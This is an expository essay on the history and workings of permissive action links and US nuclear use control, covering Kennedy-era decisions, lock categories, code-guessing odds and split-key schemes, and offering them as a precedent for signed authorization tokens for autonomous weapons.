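# Permissive Action Links and Coded Control of Nuclear Weapons as a Precedent for Authorizing Autonomous Forces

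## Authorizing, authenticating and enabling a weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock, built into a nuclear weapon or attached to it, that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. In the 1960s the United States began fitting PALs to the nuclear weapons it kept with NATO forces, so that physical custody of a weapon no longer gave anyone the power to set it off.

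PALs belong to a wider set of devices and procedures that the US military calls use control. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay unauthorized use". PALs have only ever been expected to delay an unauthorized user for a while, as the political scientist Vipin Narang points out in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019).

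Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Their designers, like those of nuclear weapons, want them to stay inert until permission arrives from somewhere else.

### One order, from the president to the missile

Only the president may order the use of US nuclear weapons, and the president needs nobody's agreement to do so. The Congressional Research Service notes in a briefing that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Its separate *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the systems that support this authority, which by some estimates number 250 and operate on the ground, in the air and in space.

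The path of such an order is fairly well documented, most recently in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase that holds a book of prepared strike options. The president chooses one, or asks planners for something different, and gives the order to a command center, most likely the one in the Pentagon. Officers there first verify his identity using the "biscuit", a plastic card with a random code from a machine at the National Security Agency. When the code matches, the command center turns his order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads.

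Launch crews receive the message within seconds. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its code with the one in the message. If the codes match, a land-based missile crew enters the number of the strike plan into its computers, unlocks the missiles with the codes it received and turns its keys at the set time. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews get the order, while submarines need about fifteen minutes.

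Authorization, authentication and enabling are separate steps. Authorization is the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that the weapon may be used. Authentication is checking that the order really comes from the person or office entitled to give it. This happens twice, once between the president and the command center and again between the command center and the crew. Enabling is the technical step that makes the locked weapon able to respond to a firing command. The secret value used to enable the weapon is called the enable code, or unlock code.

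The president's card is used only for authentication. According to Knight-Boyle, his code confirms that he is the president and does nothing else, so the common belief that he carries "the nuclear codes" is a misconception. Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of nuclear policy, makes the same point in Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010). He writes that coded devices do lock the weapons, but the president does not hold the codes.

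Lewis was responding to a story in the memoirs of General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton. According to Shelton, an aide mislaid Clinton's card for months around 2000, and without it a retaliatory strike would have been "impossible". Lewis thinks this confuses the president's authority to use the weapons with the military's ability to launch them. A president who has lost his card still has the authority to order a strike, and the missiles still work. But he can't quickly prove his identity to the officer on the other end of the line, which could be a serious problem in a crisis.

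A crew could also follow every procedure correctly and launch on an order that the president never gave. According to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), the Pentagon's war room and a few alternate command centers hold all the codes in a launch order. A crew that finds a match therefore assumes that the president gave the order, but the match shows only that the message came from someone with access to those codes. Lewis accepts that a group of senior officials could in principle order a strike without the president, though they would be exceeding their authority and he finds a conspiracy on that scale "virtually unthinkable". Blair also worries that intruders in the computer networks might produce false presidential commands with matching authentication.

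### The always/never problem

A US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, reports that insiders call this the "always/never rule". The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate that measures which improve one side of the rule can compromise the other (Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*). A lock is one more thing that has to work in the worst conditions of a war. Someone must still have the code, the radio link must carry it, and the crew must enter it correctly. If any of these fails, the weapon will not detonate even when its use has been authorized.

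The voting rule for land-based missiles can be used to estimate roughly how a safeguard against unauthorized launch affects the ability to launch when ordered. As Knight-Boyle describes it, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of any two crews are enough to launch. Suppose that an attack leaves each crew with an even chance of being able to act, independently of the others. The chance that at least two crews can still vote is about 81 percent. The chance of having enough votes would be 97 percent if launch required only one, and 3 percent if it required all five. Suppose also that in peacetime each crew has one chance in a thousand of trying to launch without orders. The chance of enough unauthorized votes to launch is about one in 200 under a one-vote rule and about one in 100,000 under a two-vote rule.

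These inputs are invented. Real officers might also collude, in which case their votes would not be independent, and a rogue crew would still lack the unlock codes. But the arithmetic suggests that requiring a second vote greatly strengthens the safeguard against unauthorized use ("never") while making authorized use only modestly less reliable ("always"). It also suggests that requiring a fifth vote would make the force far too unreliable, with a negligible gain in safety.

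The hardest case is the destruction of headquarters. Narang distinguishes forces that "fail safe", because nobody can fire without word from the center, from forces that "fail deadly", because the people holding the weapons can fire on their own. A government that fears a surprise attack will be drawn to fail-deadly forces, and may add pre-delegation, which is authority given to commanders in advance for stated emergencies. Narang argues more broadly that every nuclear state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, whatever it does about the authority, and that states differ only in when they do so, from peacetime to deep into a war.

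The arithmetic also leaves out how people respond to controls. Feaver separates the hardware of control, such as PALs, from the "software" of rules about who holds the codes and the "wetware" of the people who follow those rules or don't. He describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly the upper ranks restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason the subordinates have to get around the restriction, perhaps without their superiors ever knowing. So a lock that interferes too much with authorized use (the "always" side) can also do little to prevent unauthorized use (the "never" side), because the people who work with it have quietly disabled it. Feaver thinks that no single balance is best and that each generation has to strike the balance again.

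### Accidents and people

Two kinds of device help meet the "never" requirement. Safety devices guard against accidents such as fires, crashes and lightning strikes, while use-control devices guard against deliberate use by anyone without authority.

The Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million. Designers meet these limits partly by placing critical parts behind a barrier that contains a "stronglink", a switch that opens only to a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Next to it is a "weaklink", a component that fails early in a fire or crash and disables the weapon before the barrier gives way.

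A stronglink looks much like a coded lock, and the handbook compares it to a combination lock, but it protects against accidents rather than deliberate misuse. Designers choose a pulse pattern that lightning or static will not produce by chance, and that protection holds even if the pattern is common knowledge. A stronglink does not stop a saboteur who knows the pattern and can send it, so a weapon can be extremely safe in the technical sense and still be usable by anyone who has the manual. Engineers can estimate the probability of an accident with some confidence because fires, unlike thieves, do not seek out weak spots in a design.

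Use control and safety overlap in practice. One common device senses whether a warhead is in flight along its expected path, which helps guard against both a dropped bomb and a stolen one. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual calls use control and safety "inseparable" because any lock designers add to a weapon must also meet the safety requirements.

The main safeguard against insiders is the two-person rule, a procedure that uses no electronics. No one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and critical steps need two people. The handbook requires each of them to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong or unauthorized, so a door guard without that knowledge cannot serve as the second person. The rule fails if both people agree to break it.

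### Whom a lock can stop

"Unauthorized use" covers very different people, and a lock that works against one may be useless against another.

- Thieves and terrorists have the weapon but no code. A lock gives the owner time to get the weapon back. Some US weapons also carry a system that wrecks critical components when it senses tampering.
- Allies may fly the aircraft or operate the missile that would carry a US warhead. The 1996 manual has American custodians hand over a weapon only when valid orders have come down both the NATO chain and the American one. A coded lock still holds if the ally overpowers the custodians.
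- A junior crew has the weapon lawfully and has trained to fire it. President Kennedy's 1962 order on the subject, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered weapons for American forces as well as foreign ones. Today missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside.
- A senior commander is harder to stop, because the lock works only if somebody else keeps the code. For officers in the command centers that hold the launch codes, the barrier is the colleague at the next desk.
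- The head of government is the last case, and no code that the government holds can stop him. Whoever keeps the code has a duty to release it on his order.

Technical controls cannot stop an unwise or unlawful order from the president, because the president has the authority to decide, the message is genuine, and the unlock codes are sent with it. Knight-Boyle writes that prevention depends on people and their willingness to stand firm. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told her that an order out of the blue would prompt questions about what was happening and why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. Officers must also refuse an illegal order.

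Blair found such assurances unconvincing. He wrote that the Pentagon would normally send the launch order to the firing crews and senior commanders at the same time, and that an attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Blair seems right about what happens once the order has left the Pentagon. Before then, the chance to object depends largely on how much time there is. If warning systems show incoming missiles, the president may have under ten minutes to decide, and the officers around him hardly any time to object. If there is no sign of an attack, the command center has time to ask Kehler's questions.

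One reform that Blair reviews would have the secretary of defense confirm that a first-use order came from the president and the attorney general certify that it was legal. Engineers could easily enough use codes to enforce this rule, but someone with the power to change the chain of command would first have to create the new division of authority.

### Authorization tokens

An authorization token is a digitally signed message that a weapon's software checks before acting. It specifies what the weapon may do, where, until when and by whose authority. The system uses two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. A commander's office uses a secret key to compute the signature, a string of digits that depends on both the key and the exact text of the message. The weapon carries the other key, which need not be secret, and its software uses that key to test whether the signature matches the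 text. If anyone alters a single character of the text, the test fails. An enemy who captures the weapon and extracts its key can check signatures but cannot make new ones. The sealed cards in the launch crews' safes offer neither protection, because sender and receiver hold the same code and that code stays the same whatever the order contains.

Proposals in this direction already exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for instance, proposes registering autonomous weapons and linking each one to its rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the plan for each mission.

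A valid signature authenticates an order, as long as only the right people control the secret key. A missile crew authenticates an order and enables the weapon in separate steps, with a pause in which someone might object. If software is built to act on any valid signature, a single check does both, without that pause. Authorization still rests with the people who control the secret key and anyone who can order them to sign. The United States has about sixty years of experience with weapons that require a code, including cases in which the code was missing, widely known or irrelevant. What can we learn from that experience about such tokens?

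## Why the United States locked its nuclear weapons in Europe

In the mid-1950s American nuclear weapons had guards but no coded locks. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked for the Air Force, studied what could go wrong. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of a real attack. Much later, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he recalled that US weapons had no safety locks before 1957 and that a single airman might have had access to one and been able to cause a nuclear explosion by himself. Iklé thought deterrence could not solve this problem, because a threat of retaliation can hold back a hostile government but can't prevent an accident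 or dissuade a madman.

Iklé's airman was an American. By 1960 the United States was also loading its weapons onto aircraft that belonged to other countries.

### One sentry on the runway

In December 1957 NATO decided to stockpile American nuclear weapons in Europe for both American and allied forces. The warheads were to stay in US custody until war came. The Atomic Energy Act bars anyone but the United States, including foreign governments, from *possessing* an American atomic weapon, but it does not contain the word "custody", according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). NATO's military headquarters took custody to mean enough control over access that someone would have to use force to get at a weapon without permission, but nobody specified how much force.

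While asking Congress to loosen the law in 1958, Defense Department officials promised to keep nuclear components apart from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander nevertheless decided to put the alliance's strike forces on Quick Reaction Alert, with complete weapons aboard allied planes and missiles. The procedures took effect that July. The Pentagon did not promptly inform the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons.

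A subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield visited fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries in November and December 1960. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. In a 2005 interview with the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew described American bombs hanging under allied planes that were ready to take off within five minutes, guarded by one American soldier, eighteen or nineteen years old, with a rifle. Agnew, who found the arrangement "ridiculous", asked the soldier what he would do if the four pilots came out and climbed into their planes, and whether he would shoot something.

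In a better-known version of the story, the sentry answers that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reproduces this version in an online survey of the locks. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* reports that Agnew told it himself at a conference. He left out the punch line in 2005, however, and the published account describes the details as hazy.

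A second account supports the main facts of Agnew's recollection. Only weeks after the inspection, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described a very similar scene while briefing Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who was reviewing NATO policy for Kennedy, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*. Two armed F-84F fighter-bombers stood inside a fence with one American serviceman. Four guards, whose nationality censors have removed from the record, stood outside. An American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner thought it clear that the pilots could take off with the bombs if they wanted to.

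Missiles had a different weakness. Some needed two keys to launch, one held by an American custodian and the other by an allied officer. The Pentagon historians wrote that US custody then hung by the "thin thread" of one key. At the same briefing, Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official, mentioned a congressman who had found the American key hanging on a control room wall.

Holifield's subcommittee reported early in 1961 that the alert procedures were legally doubtful. It said that if the executive branch wanted joint possession with the allies, it should ask Congress to change the law. The subcommittee also recommended permissive action links on all weapons in NATO Europe. Holifield later explained the reasoning at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said that American custody had become a token and that some host governments were unstable, so he worried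 about sabotage, espionage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which mutinous officers would seize the weapons.

### Agnew's coded switch

Agnew proposed putting a safeguard inside the bomb instead of relying on the fence around it. His memorandum went to Washington in January 1961 under a cover letter from the director of Los Alamos. The passage reproduced in the Columbia University survey describes a small coded receiver in the weapon that would interrupt the arming circuits until it received the right signal. A pilot who took off without authority could not then detonate the bomb.

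Agnew worked on the idea with Donald Cotter of the Sandia laboratory, who had been project engineer on the bomb that worried Agnew, and they demonstrated a prototype to the Joint Committee. It malfunctioned, showing green lights where they had rehearsed red ones, so Agnew changed his commentary to match the lights. "Didn't work but we didn't tell them," he recalled. The device was first called a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive", which sounded less like a restriction.

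At the Acheson briefing, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter suggested going further and giving host countries a code of their own, so that using a weapon would require both that code and the American one. The technical advisers thought it perfectly feasible to require signals from NATO's supreme commander, the United States and the host country. A lock could have given allies a veto over the use of weapons on their soil while preventing them from using the weapons on their own. None of the options that later reached Kennedy included an allied code.

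### Wiesner's five alternatives

In May 1961 Kennedy held back further weapons for allied forces while his advisers reviewed NATO strategy. Meanwhile, a task force under General Earl Partridge judged the safeguards adequate for weapons under US control but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies, according to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. Kennedy lifted the hold in April 1962 with an order that also told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, to produce permissive action links for the allies' weapons as soon as practicable. On May 1 administration officials explained the resumed deployments to the senior members of the Joint Committee, according to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962).

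Kennedy still had to decide how many weapons to lock. Wiesner set out the choices in a White House memorandum of May 29, 1962. He began with what a lock might be for, and listed four aims in rising order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in battle
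- making sure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized by force

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already partly achieved the first aim. The last could not be achieved until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He believed the equipment then available would give "probably decisive" protection against individual psychotics and would certainly deter unauthorized use by the troops who held the weapons. He left the legal question aside as beyond the scope of his review.

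Wiesner proposed an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code for bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so he proposed a mechanical combination lock for them as an interim measure. Short-range missiles and artillery shells would not work without an arming plug, which troops would keep in a safe that could destroy its contents. He had no specific device for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile that posed a particularly difficult problem because it was so small and might be stationed so far forward.

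The Atomic Energy Commission estimated the time and cost of five programs. The table of figures is easier to read in a second copy of the White House memorandum.

| Alternative | Weapons to be locked | Installation complete | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Warheads for Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick-reaction alert (four aircraft per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
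| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including those for British systems in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | As III, plus American forces' weapons committed and dispersed to NATO, except those on US delivery systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
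| V | As IV, plus American forces' weapons based in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Alternative I would have covered the weapons that had most alarmed the congressmen, and Alternative III every weapon that raised the legal problem of foreign possession. Alternatives IV and V make sense only if American troops are also a possible source of unauthorized use. Going from III to V would have more than doubled the cost and added eight months, though the sums were small for a weapons program. IV and V would have cost $10.7 million each in the first budget year. Wiesner did not recommend any one of the five. He wrote that all were technically possible, so the president could choose on policy grounds alone.

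Kennedy chose Alternative V on June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. He committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon already or later sent to the NATO commands, whether for American or allied use. He told the secretary of defense to submit an installation schedule after consulting the secretary of state about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies. Kennedy also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

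The memorandum, titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", covered only the NATO commands, although popular accounts often credit it with putting locks on every American nuclear weapon. It did not cover weapons in the Pacific or bombers and missiles based in the United States, including the new Minuteman force. Even within Europe, the order started a program that was due to take more than two years. *Harold Agnew* (Bartman, 2026), a profile for the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, dates the installation of locks on all American weapons in Europe to 1962, but that is the year of the order.

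### The case against locks

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962, shortly before he left to become NATO's supreme commander, that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its links, he said, American troops would be left with intact weapons they could not use. A lock installed in haste could leave the United States "disarmed in effect". Lemnitzer accepted that locks were useful in certain areas. His main doubt was about locking weapons held only by Americans, which foreigners had no chance to take.

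His fear was reasonable in the Europe of 1962. Holifield told him that the inspectors had found one base relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. In 1961 Wiesner had mentioned a four-hour communications delay somewhere in the NATO area. Stern had found that a few Soviet weapons could eliminate the top levels of command in the United States. If every weapon in Europe needed a code from headquarters, an enemy might neutralize all of them at once by destroying the headquarters. The locks were meant to prevent an unauthorized war, but they might also give an enemy slightly more reason to launch a surprise attack.

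The critics also worried about reliability, since the government proposed to rush development-quality hardware into weapons that had to work the first time. Agnew remembered the military as "tremendously opposed", first because they took offense ("you don't trust us") and second because they worried about what would happen if the code never came. The complaint about trust had some basis, because the congressional inspection had been about foreign pilots, but Kennedy's order also locked the weapons of American units that nobody had accused of anything.

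The Joint Committee itself agreed with part of this. Holifield complained that the administration had gone further than the committee anticipated. He saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships and "completely in our own hands", where the locks might only cause delay. He wanted a defense against saboteurs and seizure in certain countries. He had little patience with the argument from the White House, State and Defense that NATO nuclear arrangements should be uniform. Committee members also warned Kennedy against fitting every type of weapon before anyone had experience using the locks.

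Wiesner had anticipated most of these points in his memorandum. He wrote that the devices were simple and that by then it was generally agreed they would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. In the simplest case, headquarters could send the combination wherever it could send the order to fire. If necessary, it could release the combination to the American custodian in the field, and units would be exactly as ready as before. Agnew was blunter with the officers. He replied that troops were not supposed to fire without an order anyway, and asked how waiting for a code was any different from waiting for an order.

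Agnew's argument works only if the troops would have waited. Stern had told Acheson that the military were not worried about losing top command, because they expected aircraft commanders, as loyal Americans, to know that a war was on and attack. The lock removed that informal fallback. Stern thought the fallback was dangerous, since a commander might mistake the mushroom cloud of a nuclear accident for the start of a war, and militarily poor, since uncoordinated attacks would miss many targets. Even so, the Chiefs were right that losing it was a disadvantage. Wiesner's offer to release combinations early reduced that disadvantage, but once a unit has its combination, control again depends on its custodian. How much protection the locks gave in a crisis would therefore depend on when headquarters released the codes.

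### Why the services came round

Agnew recalled that John D. Stevenson, an Air Force major general with a background in tactical aviation, liked the idea of the coded lock from the start because it would let him move his weapons around. He had to keep them locked up in a few places, but with the coded lock he could scatter them without worrying that somebody would use them.

The alternative to a lock on each weapon was to keep many weapons together at a well-guarded storage site, which was an obvious target. In a crisis, a commander would want to disperse the weapons before an attack, but that would put them in the hands of more people with fewer guards. Coded locks eased this trade-off because control no longer depended on keeping the weapons together. Bellovin concludes in his Columbia University survey that the services were eventually persuaded because they could disperse weapons in times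 of tension, making them harder to destroy or capture, and still control their use. A lock could leave a weapon unusable if the code failed to arrive, but by allowing dispersal it also made the weapons more likely to survive an attack.

The same logic made it easier to send more weapons abroad. The number of tactical nuclear weapons deployed in Western Europe grew by 60 percent between 1961 and the end of 1963, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). When further deployments were authorized in June 1964, they were subject, where applicable, to the lock policy of Memorandum 160. Much of the growth fulfilled earlier promises to allies, and locks were not its main cause. But Kennedy had restarted deployments to allied forces and ordered locks for their weapons in the same document. With 60 percent more weapons, the risk per weapon has to fall by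 about three-eighths to keep the total risk the same.

### Nineteen years of interim locks

In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the program in the government's most urgent category. Some locks were already in place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which appeared in the first and narrowest of Wiesner's alternatives, still had none. According to the Columbia University survey, Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles if necessary to prevent a launch without the president's explicit permission.

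The work took far longer than the August 1964 target allowed. When two NATO members fought in 1974, the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no permissive action link, and equipping the rest took about two more years. Bellovin cites an estimate from a 1987 study by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver that about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks in 1981.

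Half the weapons in the 1981 figure had only the simple combination locks that Wiesner had accepted in 1962 as a stopgap for bombs that could not easily take anything better. He had wanted engineers to build electronic locks into all future weapons and to develop improved devices for the old ones. If the improved devices came slowly, the stopgaps would have stayed in use until the weapons were retired, which may explain much of the delay. Mechanical locks were still in use in 1987.

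## How permissive action links and their codes work

The coded lock that Agnew proposed grew out of a device for preventing accidents. Engineers at Sandia were already fitting warheads with sensors that detect whether a weapon is in flight. These sensors were no use for nuclear demolition charges, which soldiers carry to the target and leave there. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that could serve instead. It sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. As with a stronglink, the pattern did not have to be secret. After his tour of the NATO bases, Agnew saw that the same switch could stop a person if only a few people knew the pattern.

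### From three digits to twelve

The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes coded switches as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls", so guards and rules still mattered. Purely mechanical locks did the same job on demolition charges, artillery shells and some short-range missiles.

Officials sort the electrical locks into lettered categories. Public lists, such as one on the reference website Nuclear Weapon Archive, have no Category E.

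| Lock | Code | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Blocks arming without needing any power; some versions let two people hold half the combination each |
| Category A | One code of four digits | Opens on the ground, when a crew plugs in a portable controller |
| Category B | One code of four digits | Also opens from an aircraft cockpit; crews can check the code, change it or relock the weapon; later models limit wrong tries |
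| Category C | One code of six digits | Locks up after too many wrong tries |
| Category D | Several codes of six digits | Accepts different codes for unlocking, training, relocking and disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Works much like Category D, with a longer code |

Published accounts disagree on details. Some give Category A five digits, and Category C may only be a late model of B.

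Category A suited missiles because a crew could unlock the warhead on the ground shortly before firing. The early equipment was clumsy. The demonstration set weighed about 25 pounds with its batteries, and Sandia's engineers carried it as hand luggage on flights to Washington. When batteries and chargers began to fail in Europe, Sandia sent two engineers to work on the problem with the troops. The officers who had doubted that rushed hardware would be reliable were partly right, although the failures were in the lock's supporting equipment.

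If the bomb on an alert aircraft can be unlocked only on the ground, a commander must either unlock it before takeoff or send the pilot up with a bomb he can't use. Category B links removed that choice by letting a pilot take off with a locked bomb, receive the code by radio and enter it in the cockpit.

Category D was designed for selective release. By the 1970s, American plans no longer assumed that a president would use all the weapons or none. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a textbook by Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, explains that the president now needed to unlock chosen batches, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany. The State Department document describes a Category D lock as holding six unlock codes, any one of which permits arming. If a shell in Germany shares one code with the other shells there and another with every weapon in Europe, a single broadcast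 can unlock either group. A training code lets a crew rehearse the whole procedure and get a realistic response while the weapon stays locked.

### Guessing a code

Suppose a thief needs ten seconds to enter a code and see whether it works. A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so trying them all would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and on average the thief would succeed in half that time. Such a lock gives the owner roughly a day to find the weapon.

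A limit on the number of tries stops a thief from working through every possible code. If the lock shuts down after ten wrong codes, the thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code.

| Code length | Time to try every code | Chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 2.8 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 4 digits | 28 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 digits | 116 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | about 317,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

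The ten seconds and the ten tries are assumptions, and the real limits are not public. The figures also hold only for a random, secret code, and critics later disputed that the Minuteman missiles had one.

Each extra unlock code adds flexibility but also makes a guess more likely to succeed. If any of six codes will open a Category D lock, ten guesses have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of hitting one, six times the 1 in 100,000 chance with a single code. The chance is still small, and the longer codes of Category F more than offset the increase.

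Anderson writes that designers assume a hostile government would sacrifice some stolen bombs to get one that works. With twenty stolen weapons and ten tries on each, a thief has 200 guesses, or about a 2 percent chance of opening at least one four-digit lock, whether or not the weapons share a code. If they do, the code that opens one weapon also opens every other that has not yet shut down.

The limit on tries can also lock out authorized users, because too many wrong codes on the latest locks disable the weapon until a factory rebuilds it. Typing mistakes alone are unlikely to cause this. A crew that gets one digit in a hundred wrong will mistype a twelve-digit code about 11 percent of the time, but the chance of doing so ten times in a row is less than one in a billion. A crew that received the wrong code, however, will fail every time. Anderson reports that the American weapons laboratories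 found codes of more than twelve digits unusable in battlefield conditions, which may explain why the published lengths stop there.

### Going around the lock

A thief who can't guess the code may try to bypass the lock. To prevent this, the first designers relied mainly on burying the switch so deep inside the weapon that nobody could reach it without taking the weapon apart. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, judged that bypassing the early locks was difficult but possible.

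No lock is indestructible, so in 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began working on a different principle, that interfering with the lock should ruin the weapon. By 1964 they and their colleagues at Sandia had shown that this could work, and designers later built it into weapons with Category D and F locks. Wiesner had said this protection was still missing in 1962.

The Department of Defense distinguishes two ways of disabling a weapon without a nuclear explosion. In command disablement, its guards choose to destroy critical components, for instance because an enemy is about to overrun the site. An active protection system disables the weapon automatically when its sensors detect tampering. In the early 1960s, troops would have had to destroy threatened weapons by detonating explosive charges attached to the outside, which would also have scattered plutonium.

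Sandia's engineers found these protections hard to test because nobody had defined what an attacker might try, whereas most weapon parts have a specification to meet. So the laboratory assigned some of its staff to attack what others had designed. It had already sent an early lock to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, where specialists spent about two weeks trying to discover the code and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same division as Wilkes, then found it. A later Sandia manager concluded that an attacker's deep knowledge of such switches might matter more than independence from the designer.

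The weapons laboratories set a very high standard for permissive action links. According to a 1987 assessment that Anderson quotes, even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and the assessment covers only the newest locks of the time.

### Two people, half a code each

Under the two-person rule alone, one of the two could still learn the whole code and come back later. Split knowledge deals with that risk by giving each person only part of the code. On some four-digit mechanical locks, two custodians could each set and hold two digits.

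Giving each of two custodians half of a code makes it easier for either of them to guess the whole. A custodian who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 combinations left to try, which takes about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. If the lock allows ten tries, his chance of opening it is 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a stranger. To keep the original protection against a corrupt custodian, the code would have to be twice as long.

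Anderson describes a neater method, which banks use for the keys of cash machines. If the code is 7305, the first custodian might get the random number 4182, and the second would get the difference, 3123. (If the difference is negative, the method adds 10,000.) The two numbers add up to 7305. Either custodian alone still faces all 10,000 possible codes, because each code matches some value of the other custodian's number.

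In wartime, one of the two people needed to supply a code may be dead. In 1979 the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found ways to let any two people from a larger group recover a secret. The code can be represented as the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each officer given one point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the code, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the code. A government could require three generals, or two generals and a minister, by replacing the line with a plane.

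Anderson says that fear of a strike on Washington helped inspire this mathematics, because planners wanted commanders to be able to unlock weapons jointly if the president and his successors were dead. The group has to be large enough that two members will survive and be able to act. It also needs rules of succession, because a deputy might otherwise inherit a dead commander's share while still holding his own.

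### Making, storing and changing codes

Soon after the first locks were introduced, Cotter and his Sandia colleague Leon Smith went to Europe to help American officers work out how to manage the codes and release them on the president's order. Cotter later said that keeping the codes in too many places weakens control, while keeping them in too few lets an enemy destroy them all.

The NSA generates and distributes all the unlock and launch codes, according to The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*. A largely automated plant in Maryland also packages physical keys and logs security violations. The codes then have to reach both the headquarters that will release them and the weapons that will accept them. Bellovin found that they were "moderately widely distributed", with encrypted copies at air bases, though individual weapon commanders did not hold them. At some bases, the copies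 were among the first things to destroy in an emergency. He suggests that the order to use the weapons could itself carry the key for decrypting the copies, so that no one at the base could read the codes before the order arrived.

A technician who opens a weapon to change its power supply may learn its code, so it isn't safe to use the same code in every weapon. But the president has to be able to unlock thousands of weapons with one message. A calculation that is easy in one direction and practically impossible to reverse can meet both requirements. For example, headquarters could combine a master code with a bomb's serial number to produce the code for that bomb. A technician who learned the bomb's code could not work back to the master code, as long as the master code was long enough. If it had only six digits, a computer could try all one million possibilities and keep the few that produced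 the bomb's code.

By the mid-1990s the military had accumulated thirty to forty years' worth of different code equipment for different weapons, and it was getting hard to maintain. Sandia started developing a single replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995. It was first used in Europe, in the early 2000s, according to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*. Custodians use it to plan, store, track and change codes and to lock and unlock weapons. The field equipment fits in a small suitcase, and its main component is a cryptographic processor that looks like a sturdy metal laptop.

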